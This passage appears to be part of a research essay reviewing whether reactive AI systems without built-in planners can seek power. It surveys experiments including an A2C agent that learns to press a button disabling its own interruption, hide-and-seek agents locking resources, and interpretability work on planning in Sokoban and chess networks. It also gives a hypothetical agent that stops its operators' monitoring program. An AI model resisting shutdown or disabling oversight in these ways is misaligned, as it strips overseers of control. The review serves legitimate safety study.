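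Another commenter asked why humans evolved to search over actions if a bundle of heuristics would have worked as well. The commenter withdrew the question on realizing that Barnett allowed subroutines that search, but it is still a good one. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, suggests that the answer depends on the task. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a system that searches, whereas human survival in the savanna does seem to have benefited from search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* points out that search takes computation and memory that a network of fixed size could use for a better policy. Training might therefore favour better reactions over search, though the essay allows that it could still select for control and goal-directed behaviour. If so, demanding tasks could extend the reach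 of reactive systems without turning them into planners.

### Searching by trial

A reactive policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it reacts to next. It can therefore search by trying actions in the world instead of simulating them in a model. Suppose again that a route has 20 steps and that the policy chooses correctly at each step with probability 1/2, but that a mistake now leaves the system where it was, able to try again. It will finish the route after about 40 actions on average.

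The policy needs some source of variation for this. If it always gives the same response to the same input, it will repeat its first mistake forever. Random choice is enough to prevent this, and so is a memory of failed actions combined with a learned tendency to try something else. Neither requires the policy to predict what any action will do.

A comment below Barnett's post gives the example of an ant colony, which searches by combining the behaviour of many ants, whether or not any single ant searches internally. The same behaviour occasionally produces a death spiral, in which the ants follow one another in a circle. An ant that responds only to the trail in front of it keeps walking, while a planner with a map could work out that the path leads nowhere.

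Trial and error works best when failed attempts have little consequence and nobody intervenes. A program can try a thousand settings in a configuration file, or rerun a script after every error message. But people respond to failed attempts to seize power from them. If an operator notices that an agent has tried to copy itself to another machine, the agent is unlikely to get many more tries. Trial and error therefore helps a reactive system more with the technical steps toward power than with the steps that people are watching.

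### What a competent agent has to encode

The replies so far accept that a system could have wide reach without a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that under certain conditions this is impossible. They consider an agent that chooses its actions according to a goal it is given, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to respond to how likely each course is to succeed.

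The theorem has these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the state completely and does not choose at random.
- For every goal of up to n subgoals, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any policy could achieve.

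Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state. For n greater than 1, anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever works 80% of the time, and the agent's goal involves pulling it 100 times. By moving left first, the agent bets that the lever will work at most k times, and by moving right first, it bets that the lever will work more than k times. An optimal agent chooses the likelier result, so it moves right when k is 79 and left when k is 80. From this switch, we can infer that the lever works about 80 times in 100. Such a goal has 201 subgoals, and if δ is 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most about 0.04.

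The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals. Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if its success rate stays within a fixed proportion of the best possible for long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every length, which violates the last assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

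Agents that pursue only the immediate results of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover useful limits on the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even an optimal one, so such an agent does not need a model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and observe only part of their environment. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be less than 1/2. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, so the agent need not be as general as the original statement suggests.

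### Having a model without planning with it

Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, so the theorem does not show that every capable reactive system is a planner. Suppose an enormous table listed the right action for every goal and every possible history. The betting procedure would recover an accurate model from this table, although looking up an action in it involves no comparison, because the researchers make the comparisons when they work out what the agent's choices imply.

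The difference matters when the agent meets a goal outside the set it can handle. A planner could use the same model to work out what to do. The table has no entry for the new goal, even though it contains all the information a planner would need. Richens and colleagues suggest that implicit models could help explain why systems sometimes perform tasks they never trained on. This would require some part of the system to use the model, which the theorem does not guarantee.

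The theorem also leaves out much of what matters for power-seeking. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes a shutdown that the agent can't reverse. It also guarantees little about rare events. If an operator intervenes with probability 0.001, the error could be as large as 0.003 with the same n and δ as before. An agent could therefore be very good at its tasks without encoding how likely people are to interfere with it.

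The agent in the theorem is also general only in that it can pursue many goals in one environment, while the objection about reach concerns unfamiliar environments. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt to conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Adapting requires knowing which variables cause which, and an agent can lack some of this knowledge as long as its environment stays the same.

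### What reach would require

A reactive system could take a new route to power if each step resembled something from its training closely enough to trigger a useful action. The longer the route, the more accurate these reactions would have to be, unless the system could retry failed steps. The reactions would also have to keep serving the same end as circumstances changed. An explicitly represented objective would help, and a system could in principle have one without searching. Without one, the system would depend on separate habits that happened to support each other.

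These conditions are hard to meet for a plot that involves deceiving several people over months, but much easier to meet when a single familiar action has an unfamiliar effect. Suppose an agent has learned to speed up its work by stopping background programs that use a lot of memory, and one day the largest such program is the one its operators use to monitor it. The agent may stop that program too. It would then have escaped some oversight without ever having been rewarded for doing so, and without needing to predict anything about its operators.

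## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents that have no planner

Researchers have built small environments in which an agent can gain control but gets no reward for control itself. Depending on the environment, the agent may be able to disable an off switch, lock up objects its opponents need, or change the habits of the users it serves. The agents in these experiments had no built-in planner. Most learned by model-free reinforcement learning, and a few learned only to predict. Their networks might still have learned to look ahead, but their behavior and what their training rewarded are informative either way.

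### How an update rule treats interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked how people could interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half of the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes then brings only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors that its owner never intended.

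"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposes treating an interruption as a change to the agent's actions instead of an event in its environment. When somebody interrupts the agent, a fixed rule temporarily chooses its actions, for example by stopping all movement. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

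Whether a learner meets this condition can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning, the cart's method, updates an action using the highest value available in the next state, whatever the agent actually does there. A forced action therefore doesn't lower the value of the action before it. A closely related method called Sarsa uses the action that the agent really takes next, a′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

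If an interruption forces the next action, a′, to be a bad one, the agent's value estimate Q(s, a) falls, and the agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. In the second state, it can earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur on at least half of the visits to the second state, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns values that include the interruptions, so it stays in the first state, while Q-learning still moves to the second.

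Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. The proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they cover pauses but not permanent shutdown. They also assume that the agent keeps exploring, so the interruption button must sometimes fail at first. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly are as easy to fix.

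Sarsa learns to avoid interruptions and Q-learning doesn't, though neither algorithm predicts what the person who can interrupt it will do. "Safely Interruptible Agents" also describes an idealized planner, which no real computer could run, that can be made safely interruptible. Planning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to resist interruption.

Q-learning is unaffected by interruptions only if they replace the agent's chosen actions with other actions. The guard in the warehouse instead ended the cart's run, which Q-learning handles as part of the environment. Further training could therefore teach the cart to lock him out.

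### The off-switch task

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested these predictions on neural networks in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their agent has to cross a small grid through a narrow corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point at every step. In half of the episodes, an interruption in the corridor holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption.

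In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, walking straight to the goal takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nothing interrupts the agent, while pressing the button on the way takes 12 steps and earns 38. Because an interrupted episode scores about −100, the direct route averages about −29, so an agent maximizing its score should press the button.

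Leike and colleagues trained two model-free agents, A2C and Rainbow, each with a small network of two hidden layers. A2C adjusts its policy directly using a policy gradient, while Rainbow extends deep Q-learning. They trained each agent for a million steps from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions and left the button alone, as the theory predicts.

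Rainbow's result depended on a detail of the code. During an interruption, the environment replaces the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up", which keeps the agent in the same cell. The researchers had to change their implementation so that Rainbow updated the value of "up". Otherwise, every interruption would have lowered the estimated value of "left", the move that leads to the goal.

The A2C agent received no reward for pressing the button that prevented its interruption, and the detour lowered its score by four points each time. It learned to press the button because it reached the goal more reliably afterward. This is a clear case of an agent learning to prevent its own interruption without a built-in planner.

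Rainbow is evidence against the more general claim that training makes an agent learn to favor any means that is very useful and easy to discover. Pressing the button would have gained it about 67 points per episode on average, and it had a million steps in which to discover this. Whether training produces resistance to interruption depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm used in the next two studies, is a policy-gradient method like A2C.

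### Boxes, ramps and locks

The off-switch grid contains little besides one useful device. The OpenAI study *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gave agents many more objects and an opponent. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, two ramps, and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab objects, and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

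At each step, the hiders receive 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers can't move and nobody receives these rewards, so the hiders have time to prepare. All agents lose points for straying too far from the play area, but no agent is directly rewarded for using boxes, ramps or locks.

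The agents trained by playing against each other, and each new strategy gave the other team something new to learn.

| Episodes of training | What the agents had learned |
|---|---|
| Early in training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
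| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later still | Hiders lock every box before they build |

In the last strategy, hiders lock boxes that they don't need for their shelter, so that the seekers can't use them. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. This is close to the resource-gathering in the classical argument. It also gives the hiders power over the seekers, because it removes the seekers' options while the hiders can still unlock the boxes. As with the off switch, the agents learned to do this because it helped them earn a reward for something else.

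The researchers had expected the locked ramps to end the contest, and were surprised when seekers got past the hiders' defences by riding on boxes. This works because the simulation lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box it is holding. No designer had intended the tactic, which emerged through trial and error during training. But training was still changing the policy throughout, so the result doesn't show that a finished policy can find a new route by itself.

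The standard version also needed 132 million episodes to reach the stage at which hiders lock the ramps, and runs that used much less data for each update never reached it. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the environment less. Baker and colleagues also tried rewarding single agents for reaching situations they had rarely met. These agents moved boxes a lot when the measure of novelty covered only box positions, but much less when it covered more of the environment. The hiders learned to use boxes without this reward, because competing against the seekers made boxes useful.

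### Keys beyond their use

Training can also attract an agent to a resource it has no further use for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent in randomly generated mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, but picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then stopped training and put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

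The agent routinely made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them could never open anything. This delayed its reward. Occasionally, instead of opening chests, it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. The main text gives no figure for how often any of this happened.

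In the training mazes, taking every key was close to the best strategy, because there was a chest for each key to open. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the task and makes the same point about levels with 3 keys and 10 chests. An agent that valued keys for their own sake would collect them somewhat too early in these levels, but it would still go on to open chests, so training there does little to correct that preference.

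The experiment resembles a devaluation test, since the agent takes surplus keys even though they are worthless. But a planner whose goal was to collect keys would have taken them too, so the behaviour alone doesn't prove that the agent was merely reacting. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The experiment does support the prediction that an agent trained by reward can pursue a means past the point where it is useful.

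Another of their experiments shows more clearly how such an agent chooses its actions. PPO trains an actor, which selects actions, together with a critic, which predicts future reward. The agent was trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end, and the critic learned to predict the most reward at that wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through and continued to the right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. An agent that chose its actions by the critic's predictions would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it.

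### Short-sighted learners that change their own inputs

The button, the locks and the keys all bring reward later, so training an agent only for immediate reward, like the short-sighted cart, is one possible precaution. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that this precaution can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's later inputs caused by its own behaviour. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

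One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next reward by 1. Over time, an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2. The agent's whole policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, so it could not have contained a plan. After training by a policy-gradient method with the discount factor γ set to 0, the agent almost always defected, as intended.

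They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and, at fixed intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only for immediate reward, but cooperation often spread because the outer loop copied learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Larger populations and shorter intervals made this more common.

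Cooperation could spread even when the outer loop compared the agents after every step, probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit of that. Ordinary Q-learning with γ at 0 can make the same mistake without an outer loop. If the agent mostly repeats its last move, cooperating usually earns it 0 and defecting usually earns it −1/2. The two actions then look about equally good, even though defecting is always better at the moment of choice. In three of five runs, the Q-learner cooperated 80–90% of the time.

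A system that only makes predictions can also learn to make a worse prediction now that makes a later one easier. Krueger and colleagues trained one to predict two random numbers that both average 0, so 0 is the best guess for each. But if its guess for the second number exceeded 0.5, the first number would not vary at the next step and would be easy to predict. The system did not take advantage of this under ordinary training, but it often did under population-based training with a large population.

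The researchers also simulated a news site. A small network predicts which kind of article each visitor will click, and its predictions determine which article appears at the top of the page. Seeing an article on a topic increases a visitor's interest in that topic. Visitors who like what they see come back more often, and others gradually stop visiting. The network's training rewards only accurate predictions, but it can become more accurate either by modeling its visitors better or by ending up with visitors who are easier to predict.

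Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. At the same level of accuracy, recommenders trained this way shifted their users more than the others did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The designers built this effect into the simulation, so users would have changed somewhat in any case, but population-based training increased the change.

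Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that another learner would benefit from whatever it had invested. This mostly worked in the two simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting. It did not work well for the recommender.

These results show that a developer can train every component for immediate results and still get a system that sacrifices some of them for later ones, which weakens a common assumption about safety. No part of the training has to predict anything, as long as some process keeps whatever has scored well. A company that trains several recommenders and keeps the one with the best figures after a month is running a slow outer loop by hand. But influence over future inputs does not always bring power in the sense of having more options. If a site is left with a single type of visitor,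 its visitors are easier to predict, but the site may be able to do less.

### Power scores in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) measures power more broadly. In each of its 134 text games, the player reads scenes and chooses actions from a menu. Labels on the scenes record several kinds of power along with deception, harm and other conduct, so researchers can score both a player's behavior and its points.

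The reinforcement learning agent is a network called DRRN, which estimates the value of each choice from the text. It has no model of the game to plan with. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses the same kind of agent and trains a separate one on each test game for 50,000 steps. A game lasts around 100 steps, so each agent plays its game hundreds of times.

Pan and colleagues found that agents trained for reward were less averse to power than a player choosing at random. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) adds that such agents were the best at achieving their goals and had the highest rate of unethical behaviour.

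This is weak evidence of a general tendency. Pan and colleagues published scores for 30 of the 134 games, which they chose because agents trained for reward behave badly in them. The result shows that reward can teach an agent to gain power in games where power or harm correlates with points, but not how common such games are.

It is also unclear how much of the power the agents gained was a means to something else. If a game awards points for becoming mayor, an agent may become mayor just for the points. The A2C agent's button-pressing is better evidence of instrumental behavior, since pressing the button earned no reward in itself.

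More recent work on agents of this kind has not clearly moved beyond small environments. *The Veto Variable*, a preprint from September 2026, identifies gridworld-scale reinforcement learning as the setting in which researchers have measured power-seeking. It cites POWERplay, a toolkit that Harris released at Gladstone AI in 2022 for measuring the incentives in an environment, including environments with several agents. Such an incentive means that power would be useful, but a trained agent may not respond to it, as Rainbow illustrates. The preprint treats it as an open question whether today's most capable systems represent shutdown as a cost.

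Several other measurements from 2026 use language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the safety gridworlds, including the off switch, with language models as the agents. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated Linux system and estimated power-seeking rates of 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. Because these models have also learned from human writing, such results can't isolate the effect of training by reward.

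### How far the behaviour transfers

These experiments show that training can produce power-seeking, but they don't test whether it transfers, because none offered a trained agent an unfamiliar means to power. A2C pressed a button that it had pressed many times before, and the hiders locked the kinds of objects they had practised with. The short-sighted learners and the text-game agents also showed what they had learned in the environment where they had learned it.

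Leike and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained A2C and Rainbow agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one cell. Average scores fell to −78.5 for A2C and −72.5 for Rainbow, and the agents ran straight into the lava or bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. Agents that can't cope with such a small change are unlikely to recognize a second off switch of a different design.

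They had trained on a single layout, however, whereas the key-collecting agent had trained in many different mazes and could find its way around unfamiliar ones and gather keys there efficiently. A learned attraction to a resource can therefore extend to new places and to situations where the resource is useless. But training had already made this resource attractive, so the agent did not discover a new means.

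Small changes in training can also alter which behavior an agent carries over to new settings. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

The hide-and-seek agents had the most varied training, and Baker and colleagues tested them on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. The agents could train further with a reward for each new task, which made the tests easier to pass than a true transfer test. Even so, they did only slightly better than the alternatives on three of the tasks. Another task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The agents had built shelters throughout their earlier training, yet they learned this task slightly more slowly than a network starting from scratch and ended up no better at it. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to be reused.

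These failures support the argument that learned reactions don't generalize far beyond training, at least for networks of this size. The hide-and-seek policy had 1.6 million parameters, and the gridworld agents were much smaller, so larger networks with broader training might do better.

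## Whether agents built without a planner plan internally

The hide-and-seek agents locked ramps in place before the seekers could move, although nobody had given them a search procedure. They may have learned to react to loose ramps through reinforcement over millions of episodes. Or the network may have learned to predict what a seeker could do with a ramp, which training with a model-free algorithm doesn't rule out. If the agents do look ahead, they are planners, and their behaviour is not evidence about systems that don't plan.

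Researchers have looked inside a few networks for signs of planning, mostly networks that solve puzzles or play board games, where it is fairly clear what a plan would contain.

### Time to think

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. A program generated the levels at random, so memorizing solutions was useless.

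The best agent was a three-layer network with memory that ran three times before each move. It had no separate model of the game and no search procedure. After a billion steps of training by reward, it solved 99% of new levels at the easiest setting. An agent designed to simulate possible futures solved 84%, and a network with a built-in search-tree structure solved 57%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data, and do better with more time to think. The last test is the most revealing, because extra time should be of little use to an agent that only reacts to what it sees. When they made their agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network with memory did not improve.

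An agent's behaviour still doesn't show whether it plans or follows a very good set of learned rules, and in Sokoban such rules might be enough to solve many levels. Guez and colleagues also trained a smaller network whose memory they erased before every move, so that it could not carry a plan from one move to the next. It solved about 95% of the easy levels.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Suppose a neural network steers the cart in the warehouse. If the network has already selected shelf C when the cart is at the junction, some pattern in its activations (the numbers it computes between input and action) should correspond to that choice. Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a small model trained here to predict the cart's destination from the activations. But a successful probe doesn't prove the network has a plan. If a reactive cart always turns right and then goes to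 C, anything that indicates a right turn also predicts C. So researchers also have to replace the pattern with the one for shelf B and see whether the cart goes there.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a Sokoban agent of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen.

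A probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square. It gives each possible answer k a score of w_k · g, where g is the list of these numbers and w_k is a list of 32 learned weights. These probes did much better than probes that received the picture of the board, so the network had already computed most of what was needed to predict its own moves.

Across the board, the predicted directions joined up into routes from boxes to targets. In the examples that Bush and colleagues examined, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Sometimes a route first followed an obvious path that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. When the agent had to wait five steps, its routes came to predict its later actions more accurately. During training, the routes appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability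 to benefit from waiting.

The researchers then built levels with a short and a long route to the solution. The agent normally takes the short one. To change its plan, they added the weights w_k for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the weights for the desired direction to those at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random numbers of similar size.

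| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random numbers | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random numbers worked surprisingly often, so some of these levels must have been easy to disrupt. The levels were also handmade, with 25 designs of each type in eight orientations.

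In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on their own copy of the network, using about 24,000 cases from difficult standard levels. Their probe could predict a box's movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49% of the time, and in 82.5% of cases at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Changing the planned direction of the agent worked only 7% of the time. Later work by the same group suggests this is because the network uses its plan for the agent only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

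They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points with every step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Making it wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it often did that instead of circling. Apparently, training had taught the agent to delay until its plan was good enough.

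### From a stored plan to a search

A network could store a plan without comparing it with alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore distinguished plans from search, which means generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that their network did not search, because they found no sign that it assigned values to competing plans.

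The group then studied the same network's weights directly and came to a different view. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network finds a route in roughly four steps.

1. It marks possible first moves beside each box and possible last moves beside each target.
2. Small filters, which are the same for every square, extend each path by a square or so at a time, turning mainly when the path can't continue straight.
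3. Obstacles produce negative values, and the same filters carry these back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere.
4. If two paths would push a box in different directions from the same square, they suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

To check this, the researchers erased the memory in the 59 channels (grids of numbers, with one number per square) they had identified as holding paths. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections that let paths compete left both routes active. The network had trained only on levels of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved one of 40 by 40 when the researchers multiplied the filters that extend paths by 1.4 to keep long paths from fading.

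Taufeeque and colleagues say this settles whether agents can be mesa-optimizers, trained systems that search internally for ways to serve an internal objective. The evidence for search is strong, because the network develops alternatives and discards all but one. Its objective is harder to identify. The researchers regard the strength of a path as a kind of learned value, but this strength does not reflect the path's length, even though the agent loses points for each step. The network tends to choose shorter paths because their two ends meet sooner. It is debatable whether a preference that exists only in the timing of a process counts as an explicitly represented objective.

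Steps 4 and 5 of the classical argument require only a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses accordingly, and this network does both within Sokoban.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves, without the search. It has 109 million parameters and plays at a Lichess rating above 2600, using one pass through its 15 layers per move. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and selected about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

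The researchers first ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, for example with one piece removed. They then repeated the first run with the activations for a single square copied from the second. If this changed the network's answer, that square held information the network needed. One of the most important squares was the one the player would move a piece to on the following turn, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%.

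Part of the network also carries information from that later square back to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the single number that controls this flow to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe predicted the player's following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network represents one line of play, but not whether it compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers alternatives and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions.

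The network's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move, and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move and the final layer gave a wrong one. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, which the last layers usually replaced with a quiet move. When the researchers weakened the network's emphasis on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

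A learned preference for safe moves had therefore overruled a correct calculation. This makes it harder to say whether such a network is a planner, because its moves come from both look-ahead and habit, and the balance differs between positions. It also makes power-seeking harder to predict. A network might work out a route to power but not take it because of a habit. If a change in circumstances weakened that habit, the network could then show an ability that nobody had seen.

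### Strong chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on position evaluations from Stockfish, a chess engine that searches. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network, which then plays at grandmaster strength without search. This work is perhaps the best-known example of amortized optimization, and it may seem to prove that learned reactions can replace planning even in a game famous for requiring it.

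But "no search" describes only the program around the network. Jenner and colleagues point out that this network resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may also look ahead internally, although they did not test it. Leela's network also learned from search, since its developers trained it to predict the moves that a search had favoured. So when developers train a network to copy a planner, the network may learn to do some of the planning. Ruoss and colleagues showed that a network can play very well without examining thousands of positions one by one as an engine does, but they did not establish whether it examines a few.

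### Rhymes chosen in advance

The clearest comparable result for a language model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025). The paper reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, candidates for the last word of the second line are active inside the model before it writes that line. When the researchers suppressed the candidate it was going to use, the model wrote a line ending in a different suitable word. A model that produces one token at a time can therefore choose a line's last word in advance and write toward it.

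This is the same kind of evidence as in Sokoban, because the researchers read a future choice from the activations and changed the model's behavior by altering it. But the planning covers only about a line of verse, and choosing a rhyme early is quite different from comparing the long-term results of different actions. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that explanations of this type hold only for the prompt under study, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

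Language models also show something like the overruled calculations in chess. Sandmann and colleagues cite 2024 work in which correct answers were readable in a model's middle layers but were lost in the later ones when the prompt included false examples. A 2026 study found the same pattern when a tendency to agree with the user overrode the correct answer.

### Does training favour search?

Whether these results extend to other systems depends on what training tends to produce. One reason to expect training to produce search is that search is compact. A short procedure that tries options and keeps the best, combined with a simple objective, can replace an enormous collection of rules. If training favours short programs, it should favour search.

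Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that trained networks are much less likely to use search than people commonly believed. A short program can take a very long time to run, but a network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. He also thought that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, does not favour short programs strongly enough to make up for this. He admitted that we don't really know what kinds of programs training selects.

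In the discussion that followed, Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree, with a program that tries every branch at one end and a thermostat at the other. Networks may therefore contain a little search. Others argued that search is most valuable when a system has to solve many different problems, so a network trained for one narrow purpose would gain little from it. A language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning also runs its network many times before it answers, so the limit on any single pass matters less.

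The Sokoban network helps to explain when Vendrov's argument fails. The network needed only 1.29 million parameters to search because it applies the same small filters to every square on every pass. Its computation also wasn't really fixed, since it could gain time by walking in a circle, losing 0.1 points a step when finishing a level earned 10. Mistakes were often permanent, so it was worth waiting for a better plan.

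However, the network that could not carry a plan between moves still solved about 95% of the easy levels, so reactions may have been enough for most of these agents' tasks. Waiting added only about 5%, even on harder levels. Leela's network has a fixed number of layers and does look ahead, but its learned reactions sometimes override what it finds. On this evidence, training adds search where it helps and mixes it with reactions. Vendrov therefore seems right that training won't replace reactions with search wherever it can, but wrong if he meant that search will rarely appear.

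### What this does to the earlier evidence

Some of the agents that gained power without a built-in planner may have been planning internally. The hide-and-seek policy was slightly larger than the Sokoban network and trained against opponents that exploited its mistakes. It could plausibly have learned to plan, so the fact that it locked ramps is weak evidence about how reactive policies behave. The key-collecting agent faced a new maze each time and may have planned its routes, although its collection of useless keys looks more like habit.

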